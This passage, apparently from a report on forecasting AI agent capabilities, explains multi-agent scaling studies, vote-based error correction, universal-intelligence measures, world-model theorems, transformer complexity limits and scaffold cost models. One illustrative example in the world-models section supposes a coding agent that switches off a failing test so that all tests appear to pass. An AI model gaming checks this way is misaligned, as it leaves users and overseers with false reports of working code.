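Scaffolds can also divide work among several agents. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to predict when this helps. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, agents work separately and the system combines their answers. In centralised teams, a coordinator hands out work. In decentralised teams, agents message each other directly. Hybrid teams use both a coordinator and direct messages. The study tested 260 configurations across three model families and six benchmarks.

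The best team did 80.8% better than the single agent, and the worst did 70% worse. These are relative changes, so a rise from 35% to 63% is a gain of 80%, and a fall from 57% to 17% is a loss of 70%.

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation to the results. In simplified form it is

performance = β₀ + β₁I + β₂I² + β₃ log(1 + T) + β₄ log(1 + n) + β₅P₁ + coordination terms

Here I is the model's score on an index of general capability, T is the number of tools, n is the number of agents and P₁ is the single agent's success rate on the same task. The squared term lets the benefit of a better model grow or shrink as models improve. Because of the logarithms, adding a second agent changes the prediction more than adding a tenth. The coordination terms cover factors such as the extra work the agents create for one another.

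In the first version of the study, with 180 configurations and four benchmarks, the equation explained about half the variation in results held back from the fit. It correctly predicted the best of the five arrangements for 87% of held-out configurations. Choosing an arrangement is easier than predicting a score, because the predicted scores can be inaccurate and still put the arrangements in the right order.

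Teams did best on financial analysis, where agents can study revenue, costs and the market separately and a coordinator can combine their results. They did worst on a planning task set in the game Minecraft, where each step changes the materials available for the next. Every kind of team performed 39% to 70% worse there than a single agent. All arrangements had similar computing budgets, so sending messages left a team with less computing for the task itself. This hurt performance most on tasks with many tools.

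Adding agents tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. That threshold is an average over a few benchmarks, and I don't expect it to be the same elsewhere. The effect of a given team also differed between model families, so a rule learned from one developer's models may fail for another's.

The equation has a more basic limit as a theory, because P₁ comes from running the single agent on the task and the coordination terms come from running the teams. A developer who has already tried one agent can use the results to judge whether a team is worth building, but the equation can't predict performance on a task that no agent has attempted.

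### A million steps without an error

An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time and can't repair mistakes has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of completing 1,000 steps and effectively no chance of completing a million. The chapter on accumulating errors treated the error rate per step as a property of the model, but a scaffold can change it by querying the model more than once for each step.

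A model that gets one step in a thousand wrong has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. If three copies of the model answer each step independently and the majority wins, the vote goes wrong only if at least two copies are wrong, which happens about three times in a million. The chance of completing 1,000 steps then rises to 99.7%. The chance of completing a million steps is still only 5%, but five votes per step raise it to 99%.

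Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a more economical rule in their system, MAKER. It keeps asking until one answer leads by k votes, so easy steps need few votes and disputed ones get more. If each vote is right with chance p, and in the worst case every wrong vote goes to the same wrong answer, the right answer wins with chance

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

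Raising this to the power of the number of steps gives the chance of finishing the whole task without an error. The table shows the lead that the formula requires for at least a 90% chance.

| Accuracy per vote | 1,000 steps | 1 million steps | 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 99% | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 90% | 5 | 8 | 11 |

The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. The number of votes per step grows roughly in proportion to that lead, so in the table's examples a task 1,000 times as long needs about 1,250 to 2,000 times as many calls to the model.

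The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call gave the model the current position, the previous move and a strategy for choosing the next one, and the model returned a single move and the resulting position. MAKER discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these suggested that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. It finished the puzzle without a mistake, using a small model (GPT-4.1 mini) and requiring a lead of three votes for each move.

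Giving each call only the current position also keeps the text short, which avoids the rise in errors that Zhao and others found in longer tasks. But this works because the position contains everything needed to choose the next move, and a summary of a software project rarely does.

The method requires someone to know how to split the task into small steps before the work begins. In the puzzle, people supplied both the steps and the strategy, so MAKER's success is evidence about carrying out a long plan but very little evidence about devising one. Voting also requires answers that can match exactly, which makes it easier to use for chess moves or sums than for paragraphs, since two good paragraphs are almost never identical.

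Above all, voting requires the right answer to be the most common one at every step. Suppose a model's 99.9% accuracy comes from getting 999 kinds of step right every time and one kind wrong every time. More votes wouldn't correct that error. Repeated attempts at METR's tasks usually have the same outcome, which suggests that many failures on realistic work are similarly consistent. Voting suits long calculations, routine data processing and other procedures with known rules, provided that the errors are mostly random. Where a test can check each step, as in some programming, an agent can use the test instead, and the right answer doesn't have to be the most common one.

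*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) offers a more general theory, borrowed from the study of error-correcting codes. It models how the share of unresolved claims shrinks as agents check one another's work, and predicts that dividing a deep task into small, cross-checked pieces can bring errors close to zero. MAKER has this structure, but the paper describes the similarity as only structural, because the theory assumes that checks never approve a false claim, whereas a vote can approve one. The theory also doesn't cover debates between agents, because an agent can be persuasive and wrong.

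## What can be proved about every agent that performs well?

Most formulas in earlier chapters contain constants fitted to past results, so they can fail when developers change the model, the scaffold or the tasks. A theorem avoids this problem and can cover agents nobody has built yet. But it is hard to find assumptions that real agents meet and conclusions that help a forecaster.

### A score across all environments

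Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed an extremely general measure of performance. They began with an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = the sum, over every environment μ in E, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of an agent π, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment μ is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. E is the set of all environments with computable probabilities and a total reward of at most 1. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of π in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ.

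The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. Each extra bit in an environment's shortest program halves its weight, so ten extra bits reduce it to about a thousandth. The weights can't all be equal, because infinitely many equal positive weights would have an infinite sum. Legg and Hutter chose to favor simplicity because they consider it intelligent to prefer simple explanations. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

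IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards gets a higher score because it can learn a little in many environments.

Nobody can compute these scores exactly. Finding K(μ) requires finding the shortest program with a given output, but some shorter candidates run forever, and no general method can identify all the ones that do. A practical test therefore has to approximate the measure, which *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) calls "only asymptotically computable". AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, is also uncomputable.

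A more serious problem is that a program's length depends on the programming language, which theorists call the reference machine. Switching languages changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. The difference matters little for the complexity of very long strings, but ten bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about 1,000, which can change how agents rank.

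*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how far the ranking can change with the choice of reference machine. Suppose an environment gives the maximum reward to any agent that starts by going left, and nothing to one that starts by going right. One reference machine could give this environment 99.9% of the total weight, and another could give 99.9% to an environment with the two rewards swapped. An agent that always goes left would score at least 0.999 on the first machine and at most 0.001 on the second. The paper proves that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it nearly the top score. A version of AIXI built for one machine can rank almost last on another.

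They consider such machines unnatural, but no one has found a principled way to pick a natural one. Requiring a short translation into some agreed language still leaves the problem of choosing that language. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging agents across many environments but rejects the argument for favouring simple ones.

Forecasters have a smaller version of this problem whenever they average benchmarks. GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's own work but came first on GDPx, and forecasters can't decide by mathematics alone which tasks should count more.

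### When every method ties

The no-free-lunch theorems show that if all possible problems count equally, every method of learning or searching performs equally well on average. For example, suppose each of four switches either turns on a light or does nothing. A learner has tried three, and all of them worked. If all 16 possible patterns were equally likely at the start, two are still possible, and the fourth switch works in one of them. Any method of guessing whether the fourth switch works is therefore right half the time.

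Researchers often choose between methods by testing them on data held back from training. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, notes that across all possible problems, choosing the method that did worst on those data would succeed as often as choosing the one that did best. Even testing a theory on unseen tasks therefore assumes that the world is regular enough for past success to predict future success.

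The no-free-lunch theorems don't rule out general ability, because the real world is not an even mixture of all possible problems. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, gives the exact condition under which all search methods do equally well on average when every problem in a set is equally likely. The condition is that shuffling the values of any problem in the set always produces another problem in the set. Finding the lowest point on a map doesn't meet this condition, because shuffling the heights would turn hills and valleys into noise. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the kinds of problem people need to solve are unlikely to meet it.

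*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) looks for the structure that real problems share. At most about one random string in 500 can be shortened by ten bits or more, but real data usually compress well. Networks designed for images also learned from tables with no spatial layout, such as records of airline delays. GPT-3 favoured simple number sequences, and its larger versions did so more strongly. Goldblum and colleagues argue that one learner can work in many fields because it prefers simple patterns and real data tend to contain them.

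Wolpert cautions that we can't tell which method suits real problems just by showing that those problems are unevenly distributed. A method does well when it matches the problems it is used on. General agents are therefore possible, but no theorem can predict how well one will do without assuming something about its tasks.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens and colleagues ask what an agent must know if it performs well. They assume an environment with a finite number of states. The current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each next state, and these probabilities never change. A world model is a set of estimates of all these probabilities. The agent has at least two actions, sees the exact state, and can get from any state to any other.

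A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. A sub-goal can be, for example, to reach a certain state in the next step or eventually. Goals can also include alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

The theorem applies to agents with limited regret. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must satisfy

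agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success

If the best possible agent would succeed 60% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 54% of the time.

To see how an agent's choices reveal a world model, suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 70% of the time. We tell the robot to push the closed door ten times. Before it starts, it chooses whether to aim for at most r openings or more than r. Its first action shows which goal it chose.

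When r is 6, "more than 6" has a 65% chance of success and "at most 6" has 35%. When r is 7, "at most 7" is the better choice, with a 62% chance. A robot that always makes the better choice therefore switches from "more than" to "at most" between r = 6 and r = 7. The wrong choice at either value has a success rate more than a third below the best possible, so a robot with a δ of 0.1 must switch at the same place.

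Any probability between about 65% and 74% would produce the same switch, so the door's probability must be in that range. With 100 pushes and a perfect robot, the range narrows to between 69.4% and 70.4%. But the two goals are then almost equally likely to succeed near the switch, so a robot with a δ of 0.2 could choose wrongly when r is 69 or 70, which makes the estimate less precise. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers a model of the whole environment.

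Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each recovered probability, P, is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a true probability of 70%, this gives the following limits, in percentage points.

| Goal depth | Agent up to 10% below the best (δ = 0.1) | Agent up to 90% below the best (δ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 22 | 65 |
| 101 | 7 | 20 |
| 1,001 | 2 | 6 |

Making goals ten times as deep cuts the limit on error by about two-thirds, so even an agent that falls far short of the best must know its environment well if it meets this standard on very deep goals. But it could meet the standard without knowing the probability of a rare event, such as a disaster. For an outcome with a 0.1% chance, a δ of 0.1 and a depth of 101 allow an error of about 0.5 percentage points, nearly five times the chance itself.

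Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they were more accurate for agents that could handle deeper goals.

Agents with narrower goals need to know much less. An agent that cares only about the next step must know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) studies agents that earn as much as possible of one kind of reward. If all environments are equally likely beforehand, such an agent's choices reveal exactly n log₂ m bits about its environment, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. With 20 states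 and five actions, that is about 46 bits, far too few to describe the environment's 1,900 independent probabilities. An agent therefore needs a detailed world model only if it can achieve many different goals that take several steps.

### Average performance and hidden information

Few real agents could meet a standard on every goal in a large set. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only low regret on average. The proofs also cover agents that choose partly at random, as language models usually do.

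Competence is weaker evidence of knowledge when an agent can choose at random. On any either-or choice like the robot's, an agent that tosses a coin gets at least half the best possible success rate without knowing anything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original theorem to agents that choose at random, but only if δ is below one half. It also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough.

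Nayebi's proofs rely on a simple choice between two bets, one of which wins with chance p and the other with chance 1 − p. If the agent picks the worse bet with probability w, then

regret = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

where m is the distance between p and one half, and regret is the fraction by which the agent falls short of the best possible success rate. Suppose an agent's regret is 5%. If the better bet wins 90% of the time, the agent can choose wrongly only about 6% of the time. If the better bet wins 55% of the time, the agent can choose wrongly about 28% of the time. If it wins only 51% of the time, choosing wrongly every time costs less than 4%. Good performance is therefore evidence of knowledge only where that knowledge affects the result.

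Most agents also see only part of their environment, which *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) treats as the general case. Suppose a coding agent sees a message that all tests have passed. It may have fixed the bug earlier or switched off the failing test. If the program works for users 90% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second, an agent that remembers its work can correctly predict whether the program will work 90% of the time. An agent that remembers only the message has to treat both cases alike. If they are equally common, it will be right half the time, which is a regret of 44%.

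Nayebi proves a general version of this result. If two histories end with the same observation but call for opposite bets, each with a clear advantage, an agent that can't tell them apart must have high regret on at least one of them. This fits the results on ARC-AGI-3, where models scored much higher when the setup preserved what they had worked out. The theorem can't predict the size of that gain, which depends on how often the lost information changes the best move. The theorem applies whether the memory is in the model or in files that the scaffold saves.

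Recovering a world model is harder when some of the environment is hidden. An agent that estimates a 60% chance of success makes the same simple bet as one that estimates 95%. To tell them apart, Nayebi offers lotteries with known odds. If an agent prefers betting on its program to a lottery that wins 75% of the time, but prefers a lottery that wins 85% of the time to betting on its program, its estimate is probably between 75% and 85%. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of 0.5%, the typical error in the recovered probabilities is at most about 11 percentage points.

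What an agent must know still depends on its tasks. No theorem of this kind can show that an agent distinguishes two situations if none of its goals depends on the difference.

### From required knowledge to forecasts

These theorems show that competence requires knowledge, so a forecaster can use them to rule out some successes. An agent that can't get the information a range of tasks requires won't do well across them, however much computing power it has.

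Getting that information can take a long time. Suppose an agent must learn how often customers accept an offer. Estimating a rate near 70% with a typical error of two percentage points takes about 525 trials. At one trial a day, that is almost a year and a half. Faster reasoning wouldn't shorten the wait, but running several trials at once would, and data from similar customers might make many of the trials unnecessary. Richens and colleagues make the general point that where nobody can learn in advance how an environment works, agents have to learn while acting in it, at whatever speed it allows.

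The theorems can't tell a forecaster whether training will give an agent the knowledge it needs. Nor does having the knowledge guarantee success. Anyone who knows the rules of chess has a perfect model of how each move changes the board, but most people who know the rules play badly. Finding a good plan can take an enormous amount of computation, which these theorems ignore. (Other theorems set lower limits on the cost of solving particular problems.)

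Regret also differs from the success rates in earlier chapters because it compares an agent with the best possible one. If the best possible agent would complete 5% of a set of tasks, an agent that completes 4.5% has a regret of only 10%. We can't convert METR's success rates into regret without knowing what the best possible agent would achieve. Goal depth also differs from the time a task takes a human, since a four-hour task might have three sub-goals or three hundred.

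### Do language-model agents meet the assumptions?

Some of the assumptions suit language-model agents well. These agents can pursue many different goals on instruction, and the theorems apply to the model and scaffold as one system. Cifuentes and Nayebi drop the requirements that the agent see everything and that it never choose at random.

Other assumptions are harder to drop. The original theorem requires every state to be reachable from every other, but an agent that deletes a database with no backup can't return to its earlier state. The theorem also assumes fixed probabilities, but websites change and people adapt to what agents do. Both assumptions are more realistic in a test environment that returns to the same starting point after each run. Nayebi suggests that one of the stronger results, which recovers explicit rules for how the agent's predictions change with each new observation,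 could hold in limited workflows that can be reset like this.

The goals in the original proof are also unnatural, as Harwood and colleagues note. Few users would ask an agent to repeat an action 100 times and have it work at most 70 times. A language model might fail at this because it loses count, even if its world model is accurate. Doing well on ordinary coding tasks doesn't show that an agent could achieve the goals in the proof, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a successful coding agent has an accurate world model.

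How much an agent must know in advance also depends on when it must choose. In the door example, the robot must choose before its first push, so it needs to know how the door behaves. A coding agent can usually open the files and run the program before deciding what to do. It can succeed with software it has never seen if it can learn enough by experimenting and its mistakes are reversible.

Nayebi suggests that the lottery method could help researchers study the most advanced agents in open-ended settings. Researchers could ask coding agents to bet on the results of their own actions, such as whether a change will break another part of the program. They could then test whether agents with more accurate estimates succeed more often at long tasks of a kind they haven't tried before. If accuracy didn't predict success better than past success rates and the time humans take on the tasks, poor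 knowledge of the environment would be less likely to explain why these agents fail.

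## Are some tasks provably out of reach or too costly?

The theorems about world models don't account for how much computation an agent needs to turn knowledge into a plan. Computational complexity theory studies these requirements, and some researchers have used it to argue that AI agents will never do certain kinds of work. Language models do have provable limits, but most of these apply to a model that answers immediately, and they weaken or disappear when the model can write out its reasoning or run a program.

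### How work grows with the size of a problem

Complexity theory studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with n, the size of its input. Sorting n names takes roughly n log n steps. Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers (matrices) by the schoolbook method takes about n³, and trying every subset of n objects takes 2ⁿ. For n = 100, these come to about 700, a million and 10³⁰ steps. At a billion steps per second, a computer would sort the names or multiply the matrices almost instantly, but trying every subset would take about 40 trillion years.

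The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some method solves quickly, meaning in at most n², n³ or another fixed power of n steps, where n is the size of the input. The class NP contains those for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. In the subset sum problem, for example, the task is to find numbers in a list that add up to a target. Finding them may take very long, but we can check them just by adding them up. Subset sum is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, meaning that P and NP differ.

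These classes describe the hardest inputs of each size, so particular inputs may be easy. A single question, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, has no complexity in this sense because it has no input whose size can grow.

### What a model can compute in one pass

A transformer, the network design behind today's language models, produces each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers. A longer prompt gives each layer more to process but doesn't add layers. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps can build on one another for each token.

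*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) places every problem a transformer can solve in one pass in a small class called TC⁰. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, even if the circuits get wider as the input grows. If standard conjectures hold, it excludes some tasks that sound simple, such as determining whether a route exists from one place to another in a network of one-way streets.

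He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured this limit by training small transformers to combine a list of rotations, with 60 possible answers. Without written steps, a model with two layers could follow about 8 rotations, one with four layers about 30, and one with eight layers about 110. Models that wrote down the result after each rotation got every list right, up to the maximum tested length of 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced those written results with filler, accuracy fell to about 1 in 60, the same as guessing.

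Some limits don't depend on any conjecture, but they may say nothing about prompts of realistic length. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a 2024 theorem by Chen and colleagues about looking up a value in one table, using the result to look up a value in the next, and so on. A transformer with L layers can't do L such lookups in one pass if

H × d × p ≤ n^(1/2^(4L))

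where H is the number of attention heads (parts that each decide which tokens to read), d is how many numbers each head handles, p is the number of bits per number and n is the length of the prompt. For a one-layer model with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the theorem applies only to prompts of at least 2²⁵⁶ tokens, or about 10⁷⁷. More layers make the required prompt even longer.

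### What written steps add

A model writes one token per pass and reads it on the next, so writing 1,000 tokens lets it carry out 1,000 passes in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this adds to what the model can compute.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Perhaps slightly more, but still not the street problem |
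| Proportional to n | Any task of following state changes with a fixed number of states, and some others |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

(The limits in the first two rows on tasks such as the street problem depend on standard conjectures.)

Their proof has the transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape and can run any algorithm. At each step, the transformer writes down what changed. To read a cell of the tape, it uses attention to find the latest change to that cell.

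The proof makes several assumptions that real models don't meet. Numerical precision must grow with the logarithm of the text's length, and the model must be able to read all the text it has written. Attention must divide its weight exactly evenly among the chosen tokens and ignore all others. Raju and Netrapalli attribute many errors in real models to small amounts of stray attention. The proof also needs slight changes to the standard design. Even then, it shows only that suitable parameters exist, not that training would find them.

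Turing machines are slow because they must move along the tape to reach each cell. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) showed that several transformer variants can imitate an ordinary program more directly. Imitating a program that takes t steps on w-bit numbers requires about t × w² tokens, compared with t² for the older method. Ignoring constant factors, a program with a million steps and 20-bit numbers would require 400 million tokens instead of a trillion.

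### An argument for a hard ceiling

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, argue that agents can't carry out tasks above a certain complexity or check whether others have done them correctly. They start from the number of operations in one pass, which is about N² × d for a prompt of N tokens, where d is now how many numbers represent each token. This number doesn't depend on the prompt's content. For one small Llama model, they measured 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token prompt.

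They reason that a model can't carry out a task that takes more operations than this, so any correct answer is an accident. Their theorem states that a language model or an agent built on one will "unavoidably hallucinate" when a prompt contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, with n smaller than N. The proof cites the time hierarchy theorem of 1965, which shows that computers can solve more problems when they have more time.

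They apply the same reasoning to checking an answer. Suppose one agent claims to have found the shortest route through 20 cities. Without shortcuts, a second agent would have to compare it with about 6 × 10¹⁶ other routes. In *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, Landymore presented the argument to a wider audience as showing a permanent limit on what agents can do.

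The argument fails when it moves from a single pass to an agent. The limit of N² × d operations applies to each token, and an agent may write millions of tokens. Sikka and Sikka discuss reasoning models only briefly and say they will analyse them more rigorously later. They doubt that reasoning helps, because each pass has the same limit and because the token budget is too small for many complex tasks. But Merrill and Sabharwal showed that many limited passes can together solve any problem in P, so the limit on each pass doesn't carry over to the agent. The point about budgets is reasonable, but it implies only that many complex tasks would take too many tokens, not that they are impossible.

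Sikka and Sikka's theorem also has flaws. The time hierarchy theorem shows that some problems need more time, but not that any particular problem does. Sikka and Sikka use matrix multiplication as an example of an n³ task, although faster methods have existed since 1969. Also, n³ is larger than N² × d only if n is larger than d, which is in the thousands for most language models. Sikka and Sikka's theorem doesn't include this condition, so it implies that a model must fail even at multiplying two-by-two matrices.

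The route example holds only if the agent can't use shortcuts. A method published in 1962 finds the shortest route through 20 cities in about 400 million (20² × 2²⁰) steps, which a laptop can do in seconds. Many practical questions are easier still. For example, an agent can check that a given route is shorter than 1,000 km by adding up 20 distances.

### How long must the reasoning be?

*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) shows how the time hierarchy argument can give a minimum length for a transformer's reasoning. If a transformer could solve a slow problem in very few written steps, running it would be faster than the fastest possible algorithm, which is a contradiction. Merrill and Sabharwal's bounds imply that an ordinary computer needs at most roughly n² + t² steps to imitate a transformer that writes t tokens. A problem that takes at least n⁶ steps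 therefore needs at least about n³ tokens, or a million when n is 100, ignoring constant factors.

By the same reasoning, the number of tokens needed to write out a solution to an NP-hard problem can't stay within a fixed power of n unless P equals NP. But Tomlinson and colleagues point out that researchers have proved almost no useful minimum running times for specific problems, so forecasters can rarely use this argument to calculate a minimum number of tokens.

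More specific results follow from assuming that a model can carry only a limited amount of information from earlier text to later text when it writes each token. Under that assumption, the number of reasoning tokens must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input for three tasks, including deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros. GPT-5.2's reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to input length on all three, and models did much worse when their reasoning budgets were too small.

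### Programs and checkers

An agent can write a short program to do a long calculation and read the result, instead of working through the calculation in its own text. The limits on transformers then apply only to the writing and reading. Sikka and Sikka accept that a language model combined with other tools or other models can do more than a single model.

*Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) found that language models were 10,000 to 350,000 times slower than ordinary programs, and far less reliable. At those rates, a model would need between about three hours and four days for a calculation that takes a program one second. Having the model run a program instead can avoid this delay, but it doesn't remove the limits of computing in general. Trying every subset of 100 objects would still take a program 40 trillion years.

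The limit on a single pass does apply to some checkers. Developers often have a model score each step of another model's reasoning without first writing out any reasoning of its own. As He and colleagues explain, such a checker can work if each step follows simply from the question and a few earlier steps, because it can check all the steps at once. If a step depends on a long calculation that isn't shown, the checker would have to redo it, which may not be possible in one pass.

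They add that a one-pass checker that sees only the final answer must be able to solve the problem itself. This is true when there are few possible answers, since the checker could test them all in parallel, but it needn't be true otherwise. For example, multiplying two numbers to check that they are the factors of a third is much easier than finding the factors.

The computer-checked proofs of 2026 are the clearest evidence against a low limit on what agents can do and check. Even in a proof as long as that of the Riemann hypothesis, each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so an ordinary program can check every step and no language model has to judge the whole argument.

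These proofs are consistent with complexity theory. No program can settle every mathematical statement, and even finding proofs of limited length is NP-hard. But these limits apply to methods that must work on every statement, while mathematicians care about particular ones. The proofs can't show how well agents will do on work that no program can check.

### Impossible, too costly or unreliable

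People who say that agents can't do a task may mean that no agent could ever do it, that it would take too many resources, or that today's agents usually get it wrong. Evidence for one of these claims often has little to do with the others.

Impossibility results apply to every future agent, but they usually rule out less than they seem to. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. An agent could still answer correctly for nearly all the programs that people write. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes a similar distinction for factual errors, and warns against applying such theorems in practice without careful interpretation.

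Cost depends on prices and methods, so a claim that a task is too expensive can stop being true. At $10 per million tokens, the 400 million tokens in the earlier example would cost $4,000, but an agent could instead run the same million-step program on an ordinary computer for almost nothing.

The rotation task shows that a model can be unreliable at something that is neither impossible nor computationally demanding. He and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B a description of the task in words and a table of what every rotation does. The model could have solved it by writing down the result after each rotation. With its full reasoning, it got 62% of lists of four rotations right and 29% of lists of eight. It never scored above 7.5% on longer lists. No theorem explains this failure, and better training or a short program might remove it.

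Complexity classes are also a poor guide to how much reasoning a task takes in practice. *LLM Complexity* (Wu, Yuan et al., 2026) tested five models on 12 standard computing problems without tools. The rank correlation between a problem's worst-case difficulty and the number of tokens models used ranged from 0.01 to 0.21. With lists of 80 numbers, one model needed more tokens to get half its answers right when sorting than when solving subset sum. Sorting requires a long answer in which any mistake counts, while a model can often solve subset sum by trying a few promising combinations.

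Wu and colleagues propose measuring a problem's difficulty by testing a model's accuracy on it at token budgets from 1,000 to 16,000. The score is 0 if the model always solves the problem, whatever the budget, and 1 if it never does. Problems ranked similarly across models, with an average correlation of 0.83, but ranking them by the number of tokens used gave 0.84. The score was more stable than the token count when the prompt changed. Either measure might help predict how a new model will do on a problem, but someone must first run another model on it.

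### What the scaffold adds to the cost

Two agents built on the same model can pay very different amounts for the same work. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, treat the model's ability as fixed and count what the scaffold spends on model calls, memory and checking. (This is a different Zhao from the one who studied failure rates within tasks.)

Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, each producing 1,000 tokens. If every call includes all the results so far, the model reads about 5 million tokens. If each step needs only the previous result, sending just that cuts the total to about 100,000. This saving grows with the length of the task, but the scaffold has to identify which earlier results each step needs.

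An agent wastes work if it checks its progress too often or too rarely. Suppose each step is right 98% of the time, a perfect check takes as much work as five steps, and a failed check means redoing everything since the last successful one. Checking after every step then takes the equivalent of 6.1 steps of work for each useful step. Checking every 13 steps lowers this to 1.8, but checking only every 100 steps raises it to 7.9 because the agent has to redo so much.

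Zhao and colleagues derived a formula for how often to check a model's work and tested it on GPT-6 Astra, using a program that checked each stretch of work. The formula correctly identified the cheapest frequency for every price of checking they tried. They also found that giving the model a whole chain of maths problems in one call used much less input but made it less reliable, so a forecast of cost has to include reliability too.

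### The Agent Capability Problem

Lutati (2025), in *The Agent Capability Problem*, proposes a way to estimate whether an agent can afford a task before it starts. The theory treats work as a search for a solution among many candidates, in which each action provides some information about where the solution is:

effective cost = (information needed ÷ information gained per action) × cost per action

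One bit of information halves the number of equally likely candidates. Suppose an agent has to find which of about a million changes to a program introduced a bug. A million is about 2²⁰, so the agent needs 20 bits. It can test whether the bug came before or after a chosen change, but the test is right only 89% of the time, so each run provides at most half a bit. The agent needs at least 20 ÷ 0.5 = 40 tests. At $0.10 each, the effective cost is at least $4. A perfectly reliable test would provide one bit and halve that minimum to $2.

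Lutati proves that the effective cost is a lower limit on the average cost, provided that the expected gain from an action never rises as the search goes on. The proof is short. If no action is expected to provide more than half a bit, collecting 20 bits must take at least 40 actions on average. There is also an upper limit:

average cost ≤ cost per action × (I/g + M/g²)

Here, I is the information needed, g is the smallest expected gain from any action, and M is the largest average squared gain. If the gain in the example falls from 0.5 bits to 0.1 as the search gets harder, and M is 0.25, the average cost could be as high as $22.50. An agent with a $3 budget should expect to fail, and even $5 may not be enough.

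The assumption that gains never rise is doubtful for agents. An agent may spend its first ten actions writing a tool, which gives it no information about the bug but makes every later action more informative. An estimate based on those early actions would then be far too high.

The paper also defines the information needed in two incompatible ways. Its formal definition measures uncertainty about whether a given candidate is a solution, and this uncertainty cannot exceed one bit. If one candidate in a million is right, it is about 0.00002 bits, so the rarest solutions would seem the easiest to find. The paper's procedure for estimating costs instead measures uncertainty about which candidate is right, which gives the 20 bits in the example.

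Lutati tested the theory on two small problems. In one, a language-model agent estimated the slope of a line from noisy measurements. The predicted number of steps was consistently below the actual number, as the theory requires, and the gap widened as the noise increased. In the other, search programs coloured networks of 8 to 15 points with three colours so that no connected points matched. The prediction never exceeded the actual cost in 750 networks, but this is very weak support for the theory, because the prediction equalled the number of points and any program has to colour each point at least once. For networks of 15 points, the prediction was 15 steps whether the average search took 16.5 or 18.3.

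A more basic difficulty is that missing information is different from missing computation. A 600-digit number fully determines its factors, so in one sense an agent that has the number needs no more information, but finding the factors could still take an enormous amount of computation. To cover such tasks, the theory would have to treat facts the agent hasn't yet worked out as missing information, and estimate how quickly the agent can compute them.

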